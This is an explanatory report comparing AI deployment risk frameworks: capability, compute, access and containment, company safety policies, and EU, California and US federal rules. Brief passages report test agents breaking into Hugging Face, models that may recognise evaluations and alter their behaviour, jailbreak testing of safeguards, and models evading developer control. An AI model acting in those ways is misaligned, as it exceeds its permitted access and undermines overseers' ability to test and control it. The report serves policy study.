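# AI deployment risk frameworks: weighing compute, access and containment alongside model capability

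## Why a model's capability is not the same as its risk

An AI deployment risk framework is a set of rules that a developer or regulator follows to decide who may use an AI model, on what terms and with what safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote early examples, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 13 more developers agreed to publish their own (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, 2025). Most of these company rules are based on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards. Newer proposals also consider the computing power behind a model, the number of people who can use it, and the barriers between it and the systems it could damage.

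The same model can carry very different risks depending on who has access to it and under what safeguards, so whoever approves a release needs more than a test of the model. In October 2026, Anthropic published results for Claude Opus 5.5 on a benchmark of ten challenges, each of which requires a model to plan and carry out a multistage cyber operation. The model had five attempts at each. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026), the safeguards for ordinary customers stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Four attempts succeeded under the settings for security teams that Anthropic has vetted for defensive work, and 34 succeeded under the settings for vetted penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026)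 gives the success rate with no safeguards as 67.6%, practically the same as the 68% under the penetration testers' settings.

Drawing on a workshop of 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues generalise the point in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), calling capabilities "risk sources, not risks in themselves". Whether a model's ability leads to injury or loss also depends on whether someone has a motive to cause harm, how well the target is defended, and many other circumstances.

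### Six terms

*Capability* means what a model can do when well prompted and equipped, regardless of who uses it or where it runs. For Opus 5.5, the relevant figure is the 67.6% without safeguards, because blocking a prompt changes what a customer receives without changing what the model can do.

*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. One threshold policymakers have set is 10^26 operations, which *AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) calls rather arbitrary. Training compute is a loose proxy for capability, partly because the price of a given level of performance keeps falling. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that the computing used to train OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million. Two years later, another company, Mosaic, claimed to offer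 the same performance for a tenth of that.

*Inference compute* is the computing power used to run a model after training, measured per task or across all its copies. In 2026, OpenAI used its GPT-6 Cyber model to search the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The search covered 948 potential issues and cost $1.2 million, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026). Someone with the same model and a thousandth of the budget could have searched only a small part of the code.

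*Access breadth* is how many people and organisations can use a model, and how freely. In June 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. It released Claude Fable 5 to the general public, with safeguards that route requests about cybersecurity, and most requests about biology and chemistry, to a weaker model. It released Claude Mythos 5, without the cybersecurity safeguards, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

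*Reach* is the share of people and connected systems that a deployed model can affect, and it can be large even when few people can use the model. The most permissive tier of Anthropic's programme for security professionals admits only a limited group of organisations, but they test power grids, flight operating systems and the networks that banks use to pay each other. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) observe that even fairly limited systems become hard to control once people connect them to consequential decisions.

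*Containment* means keeping a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) from unauthorised people, and keeping a running model inside its permitted environment. Containment failed for Meta's Llama in 2023. Meta gave the weights to researchers on request, and within about a week they were circulating online.

Campos and colleagues distinguish containment from deployment measures, the safeguards developers apply to ordinary use, which are easily confused with it. Containment includes isolated storage for weights, strict lists of permitted software, programmes against insider threats, and the confinement of agents, which are models that take actions on a computer by themselves. Deployment measures include filters on a model's inputs and outputs, training that makes it refuse dangerous requests, and checks on customers' identity. Monitoring customers' use for abuse also belongs in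 this second group. They would measure containment by how hard the weights are to steal, and deployment measures by how often users get round them.

Deployment measures work only while the model stays under its developer's control. The classifiers that screen requests to Fable 5 are separate AI systems, so a thief who copied the model's weights could run the model without them. Training a model to refuse offers little more protection after a theft, since small teams that hold the weights can often undo that training cheaply, as Bernardi and colleagues point out. Even good containment does not stop a paying customer from misusing the model.

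### Expected harm

A short formula brings most of these terms together:

expected harm = attempts × chance of success × harm per success

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) model risk with three terms: how often a chain of events starts, how likely it is to run to the end, and how much harm follows if it does. For deliberate attacks, they split the first term into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each makes per year. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) adds a term for exposure under each type of release.

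Capability bears most directly on the chance of success. It can also raise the number of attempts, by bringing in attackers who previously lacked the skill, and the harm per success, by putting richer or better-defended victims within range. Access breadth and inference compute mostly affect the number of attempts, though inference compute also allows longer work on each one. Greater reach raises the harm per success. Containment determines whether the developer's assumptions about all of these continue to hold. Training compute is not in the formula and matters only as an indicator of capability or of the cost of reproducing a model.

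A weak model can pose more risk than a strong one if many more people can use it. In an invented example, one developer opens a strong model to a few vetted users, who make two harmful attempts in a year, each with a 50% chance of success. Another developer opens a weak model to millions of people, who make 1,000 harmful attempts in the same year, each with a 2% chance. On average, one attempt succeeds with the strong model and 20 succeed with the weak one.

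| Invented figures, one year | Strong model, few users | Weak model, millions of users |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful attempts | 2 | 1,000 |
| Chance of success | 50% | 2% |
| Expected successes | 1 | 20 |
| Expected harm if every success costs $100,000 | $100,000 | $2 million |
| Expected harm if a success with the strong model costs $2 million | $2 million | $2 million |
| Expected harm if a success with the strong model costs $50 million | $50 million | $2 million |

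If a success does the same damage with either model, the weak model is 20 times as harmful as the strong one. They are equally harmful when a success with the strong model does 20 times the damage, and above that ratio the strong model is again more harmful. Shutting down a hospital network could easily do more than 20 times the damage of robbing a small firm.

Averages also don't show how much the harm could vary. If the attempts succeed or fail independently, the strong model has a 25% chance of causing no harm in the year and a 25% chance of causing two disasters. The weak model will nearly always produce between 10 and 30 successes. Campos and colleagues want developers to state the risk they will tolerate as the probability of exceeding a given amount of damage in a year. If the limit were a 1% chance of exceeding $40 million, the strong model would break it, because each success causes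 $50 million in damage and the chance of at least one is 75%. The weak model would need 400 successes in a year to reach $40 million, which is next to impossible on these figures.

The table's figure of 2 attempts with the strong model also assumes that the vetting and security work. If someone steals the model and all 1,000 attempts use it, the expected number of successes rises from 1 to 500, even though the model's capability hasn't changed.

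The values of these terms for real attacks are much less certain. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, using estimates from human experts and from language models simulating experts. The AI systems of the time raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine. The number of attackers, their attempts, their chance of success and the damage per attack all contributed to the increase. This is decent support for looking beyond capability, but the paper includes a warning against basing decisions on the exact numbers. The nine human experts estimated only one of the nine scenarios. They disagreed far more about the number of attackers, the attempts and the damage than about probabilities, partly because a probability cannot exceed one. Still, the experts found it hardest to estimate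 the quantities that tests of a model reveal least about.

The formula suits deliberate misuse best. Murray and colleagues do not claim that their method covers diffuse effects such as labour market disruption, and Sienicki and Sienicki warn that multiplying the same list of factors in every case would obscure real differences between mechanisms. When an agent does damage while carrying out an ordinary task, there is no malicious attempt to count.

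### The argument that safety is not a property of a model

Narayanan and Kapoor go further than treating capability as one factor among several. They hold that, with a few exceptions, no one can meaningfully ask whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it.

Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks the recipient into giving up a password or installing malicious software. The criminal might ask a model for a message about an urgent project deadline that asks the recipient to open an attachment. Offices send such messages every day. Only the attachment is malicious, and the criminal has no reason to show it to the model. A developer could therefore stop the model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing any emails, which would also prevent its use in marketing and much else.

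They see the same difficulty in biology, where most of what a would-be bioterrorist might ask concerns synthetic biology in general, and in disinformation, where a propagandist can add misleading context to an accurate news summary. They therefore argue that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, where attacks reach their targets, such as email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses for phishing. They also favour searching customers' records for abuse after the fact, because an account with hundreds of queries gives an analyst far more evidence than a single request. They think a developer should judge a release by its marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what existing tools already make possible.

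Anthropic's 2026 releases support much of this. Its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company's public models block most cyber work because the skills used to fix a vulnerability can also be used to exploit it. Anthropic's remedy is to check who the customer is, which is information from outside the model. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that, to be sure of not helping bioterrorists, a developer would have to refuse all help with bioengineering, and Fable 5's safeguards come close to doing so.

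But blunt safeguards turned out to be practical. Anthropic reports that Fable 5's safeguards trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Diverting most biology questions greatly hinders a small minority of users and barely affects everyone else, whereas refusing to write emails would ruin a general assistant. How well a model's safeguards work seems to depend on how much innocent use looks like harmful use, and email is close to the worst case for that overlap.

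Narayanan and Kapoor also relied on the premise that the information a bioterrorist would want from a model was readily available on the internet, which is harder to defend now than it was in 2024. Anthropic now judges that models of the Mythos class could give malicious actors help that search engines could not. In one test, such models predicted how genetic changes affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell better than specialised protein models did. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about the laboratory work still holds, since making a pathogen takes much more than a prediction.

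### When capability sets a floor

The title of Cullen (2024), *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, is a direct reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's. Cullen argues that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its surroundings, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor do accept some work at the model level. They agree that developers should train models to refuse requests for sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them, and they want testers to probe models for early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do.

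A stronger objection is that some abilities are dangerous enough for capability alone to set a minimum level of concern, however few people have access. Under the formula, cutting the attempts from 1,000 to 2 divides expected harm by 500. That is a large improvement when a success means a stolen password, but the remaining harm may still be intolerable when a success could cause an epidemic. The reduction also depends on how well the measures behind it work. Anthropic offered outsiders rewards for defeating Fable 5's safeguards, and more than 1,000 hours of testing produced no universal jailbreak, meaning a technique that gets past them across the board. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test, and Anthropic thinks preventing them completely is probably impossible.

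Jackson and colleagues cite the international bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel mines as precedents. These bans rest on the view that some risks should be prohibited because managing them is not enough. Campos and colleagues emphasize probability and severity, but they still treat a model's capabilities as the most important warning sign for a developer to track.

Both sides want to measure capability, but they disagree about where to act on the result. Bernardi and colleagues describe harm as a chain that runs from the development of an ability, through its diffusion and use, to an initial harm and its wider impact. In a phishing case, a company can still act late in the chain by training staff to spot suspicious emails or limiting how many of them can open sensitive files. Late defences are reasonable when a failure costs money and people can learn from it,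 but they are a poor choice against an attack that has to succeed only once. A floor therefore seems justified for abilities that enable such attacks. The case for it will weaken as training gets cheaper, because more developers will reach the same ability and restricting any one of them will have less effect.

The right minimum capability threshold is unsettled. Jackson and colleagues object that current thresholds rely on unquantified phrases such as "meaningful uplift" towards a biological weapon, so two developers could test equally capable models and reach opposite conclusions in good faith.

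## How AI companies' safety frameworks treat access and scale

Developers have set thresholds without agreement on where they belong, and they revise them often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, the fifth version to take effect that year. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced the company's first framework in April 2026. OpenAI was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) by August 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework was at version 3.0 in December 2025, when METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared it with 11 others in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

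### From test to release

The four companies follow much the same steps. A developer first describes how a model could contribute to severe harm, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon, and identifies the abilities the model would need. It then tests for those abilities and compares the results with a threshold. A model that crosses the threshold needs stronger safeguards and better protection for its weights, and senior staff decide whether the remaining risk is low enough for release. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the 12 policies and conditions for halting a planned deployment in nine.

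When developers test a model, they try to bring out everything it can do, however many people will use it. They usually consider access later, when they choose safeguards. OpenAI has two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of its risk categories. A model that reaches High must have safeguards before release, while one that reaches Critical must have them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

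### Where access and scale come in

Meta gives deployment the most explicit role. It distinguishes five types and ties different duties to them.

| Type of deployment | Who gets the model | Assessment or report |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | Meta's own staff | Regular assessment of catastrophic risk, with a summary to authorities where appropriate |
| Limited | Vetted outside parties | None specified for this type |
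| Controlled | A small percentage of a product's users | Preliminary assessment, if the model is likely to be more capable in a risk area than earlier ones |
| Closed | Users of Meta's products, without the weights | Public report on risks and safeguards |
| Open | Anyone who downloads the weights | Public report, with an update if the model was previously closed |

Meta also changes its tests according to the type of deployment. For internal use, it runs its cyber tests on the base model. For its own apps and for services that other companies' software can call, testers add tools and software that helps the model work through long tasks. Before releasing weights, they also retrain the model on relevant material, because anyone who downloaded it could do the same. One model can therefore receive a lower rating for a hosted service than for a download, which is sensible. The light testing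 for internal use is harder to defend, since Meta's engineers have at least as much freedom as any customer to add tools or retrain the model.

Meta also sets a few numerical standards for safeguards. In one example, a model with dangerous biological abilities must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on a set of hazardous questions, and at least 40% of the time when testers use a typical collection of jailbreaks. The second figure is low for a public service. If an attack works 60% of the time and each try is independent, someone who tries three times has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. Meta says it may demand more where the deployment context raises the risk, but doesn't say how much more.

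Meta uses training compute mainly to decide which models to examine. Its framework covers any model trained with at least 10^26 operations, along with models likely to match or exceed earlier ones in a dangerous area. Anthropic's 2024 policy used compute to schedule tests. It called for a full reassessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute, which combines the amount of computing with gains in algorithmic efficiency, or after six months of other improvements. Anthropic's current policy mostly schedules assessments by date, with a report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

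Anthropic labels its list of triggers "capability or usage threshold", and one of them depends on usage. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity to act autonomously and to deceive. A company could push a model over this threshold by giving it more access, without retraining it. Another trigger takes account of inference compute, but only through its price. Anthropic would consider AI research automated if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. A model that could do the work only at 100 times the cost would not meet that test, although a doubling in the pace of AI progress could still trigger the threshold.

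Anthropic has also considered the number of people with access when setting its security requirements. In May 2025 it stopped requiring protection against sophisticated insiders under its ASL-3 security standard, which applies to models that could help novices make biological weapons. It reasoned that the threat came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to make this possible. The few employees able to steal the weights would add little to that number. But one thief can give many people access by posting the weights online, as happened in the Llama leak.

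Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Each is the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by a particular route if nobody took precautions. A model reaches one level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons when its help to actors with low to medium resources produces "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. This threshold includes an assumption about access, although the company classes it as a level of capability, because expected harm depends partly on the number of attempts.

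### Use inside the company

A model can do damage before its developer releases it, and all four companies now track risks of this kind. Google DeepMind has separate thresholds for machine-learning research and for misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. Either risk could arise in a laboratory with no outside customers. Meta considers a loss of control about as likely under internal deployment as under any other type, but expects cyber and biological catastrophes to come mostly from outsiders misusing a released model.

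Anthropic's risk reports must cover an unreleased model if it could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. At a minimum, this means any internal model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic identifies such a model between reports, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

OpenAI tightened its rules after its test agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move. During research, OpenAI trains its frontier models without live internet access and relies heavily on containment. As access widens, it relies more on the model's own good behaviour and on controls in the surrounding system. It also monitors every internal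 deployment in which a model uses tools. At each stage, the company judges whether the protections are sufficient for the model's "capabilities and access", so access affects the decision even though it is not part of the threshold.

OpenAI's framework is less clear about how confident the company must be before it accepts a safeguard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, welcomed the framework's attention to misalignment during internal deployment but called it a weak commitment because it rarely stated what level of assurance safeguards had to provide.

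### The cyber threshold at OpenAI and Meta

OpenAI's cyber threshold depends on what a model can do. A model is Critical if it can independently find unknown flaws in secure systems, or carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets with little or no human guidance. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced in August that it could not rule this out for Astra, a model still in development. The company introduced isolated testing environments, restricted access to networks and tools, strengthened encryption of the weights, and paused any work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the first model to reach the threshold, a finding that did not take into account how many people would use it.

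Meta's framework starts from three cyber outcomes that the company wants to prevent, each involving large-scale casualties or significant financial loss: a much cheaper or easier attack on a normally defended organisation, automated discovery and use of serious flaws in popular software, and mass fraud. In each scenario, frontier AI must make the attack significantly cheaper or faster than it would otherwise be. A model counts as high risk if its deployment could "substantially contribute" to one of these scenarios.

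To apply this rule, though, Meta has to turn it into a series of tests:

1. The model attempts simple hacking challenges, with ten tries at each. If its success rate is below 75% in every category, Meta rates the risk as moderate or lower and stops there.
2. If it reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates it high for that type of deployment, and holds the deployment back until it has run harder tests.
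3. The high rating stands if, for example, the model can take over a realistic corporate network within ten tries without setting off an alarm, or produce a working attack on a critical flaw in popular software.

The first test is easier to trigger than it sounds because the model gets ten tries. If the tries are independent, a model that solves a challenge 13% of the time has about a 75% chance of solving it at least once in ten tries.

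For attacks on networks and software, Meta's outcome-based threshold is in practice a test of capability. Meta adjusts the test to the type of deployment and treats a strong result as evidence that serious harm is possible, but it does not calculate expected harm. OpenAI and Meta would probably be concerned about many of the same models in these areas.

The two approaches differ on fraud. Writing a convincing scam message takes little technical skill, but losses become large because software can run tens of thousands of accounts and conversations at once. Meta identifies the steps that currently limit criminals, such as moving money or managing fake accounts, and sets a threshold for AI that could remove those limits. OpenAI's Critical definition would not cover a model that could do this but could not break into any well-protected system.

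Anthropic's current policy has no cyber threshold, although the company blocks most cyber work in its public models. A company's framework for catastrophic risk may therefore reveal little about the restrictions its customers face.

### Comparisons with rivals

All four frameworks consider some version of marginal risk, and the result depends heavily on the baseline. OpenAI compares the help a model gives with biological weapons to the help available from 2021 tools. For its novel weapons threshold, Anthropic uses a world where the best AI models are those of 2023. Google DeepMind and Meta use a world without generative or general-purpose AI. Because these baselines are fixed, a company can't call a dangerous model harmless just because a competitor already sells something similar.

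OpenAI and Anthropic also allow comparisons with current rivals, which removes some of that protection. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, as long as overall risk does not increase. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

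This is a reasonable worry, but every developer can use the same argument, and each release then makes the next one look less harmful. Anthropic now requires its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, to approve the risk report when a comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to proceed. The company must also explain how its models and safeguards compare with those of its competitors.

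### An outside rating of 12 frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., December 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria, most adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A framework that combined the best practices found among the 12 would have scored 54%.

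| Area | Median score | Score with every best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The overall 54% equals the average of the four figures in the last column, so the four areas appear to carry equal weight.

Risk tolerance was among the companies' weakest areas. Stelling and colleagues wanted each company to state how likely and how severe a harm it would accept, and every company scored below 25%. Many relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them. This also makes containment harder to judge. The rating criteria call for each danger threshold to be paired with a required level of protection for the model weights, and for an argument that this protection keeps the risk within tolerance. If a company hasn't stated its tolerance, an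 outsider can check whether it met its security target but not whether the target was strict enough.

These scores measure what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do. The criteria come from a framework that several members of the same team helped to write. A company with good reasons for a different approach would lose marks. Anthropic and Meta have since replaced the documents that were scored.

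Under Meta's new version, more models will reach the upper thresholds, but the rules will be less likely to stop them. Previously, a model reached those thresholds only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, and now a substantial contribution is enough. But the prescribed response has changed from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations" at the critical level, and from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" at the high level.

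### The case for putting capability first

A developer can test a model's abilities before anyone outside the company uses it, but it cannot count in advance the criminals who will obtain the model or the attacks they will attempt. Experts in Murray and colleagues' cyber study disagreed about both numbers. The developer can also influence capability directly, through training. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI likewise requires companies to define measurable risk levels based on model capabilities, though they may add other measures.

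If a company waits to see how widely people use a model before deciding how well to protect it, someone might steal the weights first. OpenAI was able to restrict Astra early because its threshold did not depend on a release plan.

Capability is becoming harder to measure. Anthropic (2026) concluded in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automated AI research, but said such judgments were increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. Meta now tests whether models can recognise an evaluation and change their behaviour during it. A low score would be less reassuring if they can.

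The argument from control also supports paying more attention to access. A developer may not know how many criminals will try to use its model, but it knows whether it plans to publish the weights, how it will vet customers and how many requests each customer may send. It can test the model under each access plan before release, much as Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 under different safeguards.

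## Legal thresholds based on training compute and user numbers

Regulators can't test every model before release, so they need a simple way to pick out the few that deserve attention. The EU and California both use training compute, but California's threshold is ten times the EU's. The EU can also consider how many people use a model, while California considers the developer's revenue.

### The EU's test for systemic risk

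The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. In *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act*, the European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and took more than 10^23 operations to train. Providers of a much smaller group, general-purpose models with systemic risk, must also evaluate those models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain strong cybersecurity.

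Under Article 51, a model can enter this group in two ways. The first is by having "high impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The second is by a Commission decision that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact, made either on the Commission's own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The EU amended other parts of the Act in 2026, but the European Commission's online edition of *Article 51*, which gives the law as of 27 July, shows no change to this test.

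A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold or learning that it will. It may then argue that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) adds that the provider must base this argument on the model's capabilities. Having few customers therefore seems to be no defence, even though it would reduce many kinds of harm.

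When the Commission itself designates a model, it uses the criteria in Annex XIII, which include benchmark results, the model's autonomy, the tools it can use, its types of input and output, and its reach. The Commission must presume that a model available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU has a high impact on the EU's internal market. It must also consider the number of registered end users, for which the Annex sets no threshold.

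The presumption about business users is weaker than the one about compute. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is included in the group unless its provider successfully argues otherwise. Reaching 10,000 business users meets only one criterion on an unweighted list, and the Commission must still decide that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models before including it.

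A provider could also contest a designation that relied on reach alone, because the Act defines systemic risk as "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. However, one of the Act's recitals treats significant impact due to reach as an alternative to such capabilities. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission, concludes that taking reach into account is legally feasible.

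### Two hypothetical models

Suppose a company trains Model A, which has 100 billion parameters, on 20 trillion tokens (short pieces of text). A common estimate of training compute is six times the parameter count times the token count, which here gives 1.2 × 10^25 operations. The company sells the model to 200 European engineering firms. The company must notify the Commission, probably before training ends, and the model counts as a systemic risk unless the company can show that its abilities fall well short of those of the best models.

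Training Model B took only 4 × 10^24 operations, so the compute presumption doesn't apply. Its provider includes it in an office package with 15,000 registered business users in the EU and 20 million end users. The Commission could still designate the model by relying on the presumption about business users and citing the 20 million end users as further evidence of impact.

Designation would give Model B's provider the same duties as Model A's, and some would suit Model B poorly. Röttger and colleagues point out that protecting a model's weights mainly addresses the dangers of very advanced abilities. If the concern about Model B is that it gives millions of people slanted information, protecting its weights will do little to help.

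### Compute, revenue and harm in California

Neither model would come under California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026 and applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, this compute total includes later fine-tuning and modification, so a developer could cross the threshold by continuing to train an old model.

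The main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, a threshold described in CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*. These companies must publish a safety framework. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to the legislative digest reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 53*.

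SB 53 defines catastrophic risk partly by the size of the harm. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) refers to a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
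- carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The single-incident condition excludes a lot of ordinary crime. If an AI system defrauded 20,000 people of $100,000 each, the $2 billion in losses would count only if the whole campaign were one incident. Compute and revenue, not the damage figure, determine which models the law covers. The covered companies use the definition of harm to identify what to look for.

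A revenue threshold spares small companies the cost of compliance. Revenue is also related to reach, since a company with many paying customers usually earns more. But a company can train a powerful model long before it earns $500 million.

New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on frontier models, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares these laws with California's. California may soon go further. In November 2026, its governor released recommendations for state safety standards, independent testing from training onwards and emergency shutdown orders, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

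### Release approval and internal use in the federal bills

The US government was already influencing AI model releases in 2026 without a statute. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request, and Axios reported in July that the administration had cleared a broad launch. An executive order provides for voluntary review before release. In August, senators argued in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, 2026) that a rigorous and predictable process needs a law.

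By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, none of which had passed. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would do the testing. That approval would come too late to prevent damage during internal use. Under the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three House members, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before both internal deployment and release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release.

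The SAFE AI Act would also let the government limit how fast a model's capabilities grow, or limit the "inputs" to its development. Those inputs would presumably include training compute, so the government could restrict compute directly as well as use it to select models for scrutiny. Hashim and colleagues believe these powers could in effect ban fully automated AI research. They see the 18-month delay before most measures take effect as the bill's biggest problem, although emergency orders would be available almost immediately.

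Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. It sets no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent organisations for testing. The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) required large developers to explain how they would decide whether to use a model internally, as well as whether to deploy it. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the July version also allowed the Commerce Secretary to suspend development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk".

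Anthropic has circulated a draft bill of its own, which would make it harder for the government to intervene. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Commerce Department could block a model's release or use only by persuading a federal judge that the model posed a near-term risk above thresholds for deaths and damage much like those in SB 53.

These rules differ in how they decide which developers to cover:

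| Rule | Training compute | Size of company | Number of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations | Not a criterion | 10,000 business users, as one of several criteria |
| SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million a year for the main duties | Not a criterion |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | More than 10^26 operations | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI; a higher tier starts at $5 billion and $10 billion | Not a criterion |
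| Anthropic's proposal | Very large models | More than $500 million a year earned from AI, or more than $1 billion a year spent on AI research | Not a criterion |

Whether the criteria are joined by "and" or "or" makes a large difference for internal use. Anthropic's version would cover a laboratory that had spent $20 billion on AI but sold nothing, while the July version of the FRONTIER Act would leave it outside both tiers, however dangerous the model it was using internally.

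### Why legislators chose training compute

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that compute is the most suitable measure for identifying models that deserve further scrutiny. One reason is that compute can be estimated before training, because a company has to reserve chips and plan its budget in advance, whereas a benchmark score requires a trained model. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in another study for the Commission, also titled *Training Compute Thresholds*, estimate that one to three weeks before the final round of pre-training, the main phase in which a model learns from data, a developer would typically know that the model will exceed the threshold.

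Compute is also easy to measure. Model A's developer could use the formula based on parameters and tokens, or work from the hardware. If 10,000 chips each average 4 × 10^14 operations per second for 35 days, the total again comes to about 1.2 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues want providers to report both estimates, because a large gap between them would suggest a mistake or a false report. A cloud company could check the hardware figure without seeing the model. Finding an undeclared training run is much harder, and Erben and colleagues doubt that the Act gives regulators clear authority to obtain cloud companies' data.

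Training compute tracks general ability. Among the 231 language models that Erben and colleagues discuss, those trained with more compute tended to be better at predicting the next word. Using more compute also costs more, so a compute threshold places most of the burden on companies that can afford it. However, Heim co-wrote both papers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent teams.

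This evidence has a serious gap. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that compute does not reliably predict performance on individual tasks, and the most feared abilities involve individual tasks, such as helping to make a pathogen or breaking into a secure network.

### Why the measure drifts

Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed falls by two-thirds each year. A developer could then match a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today with 1.1 × 10^25 operations two years from now, and with 3.7 × 10^24 after three years. The two-year model would fall below California's threshold but not the EU's, and the three-year model would fall below both.

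Distillation makes training compute harder to count. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, so the small model gains abilities that took far more compute to produce than its own training used. A regulator can decide to add some of the larger model's compute to the total. But a developer that distils a rival's model through the rival's public service may have no idea how much compute the rival used.

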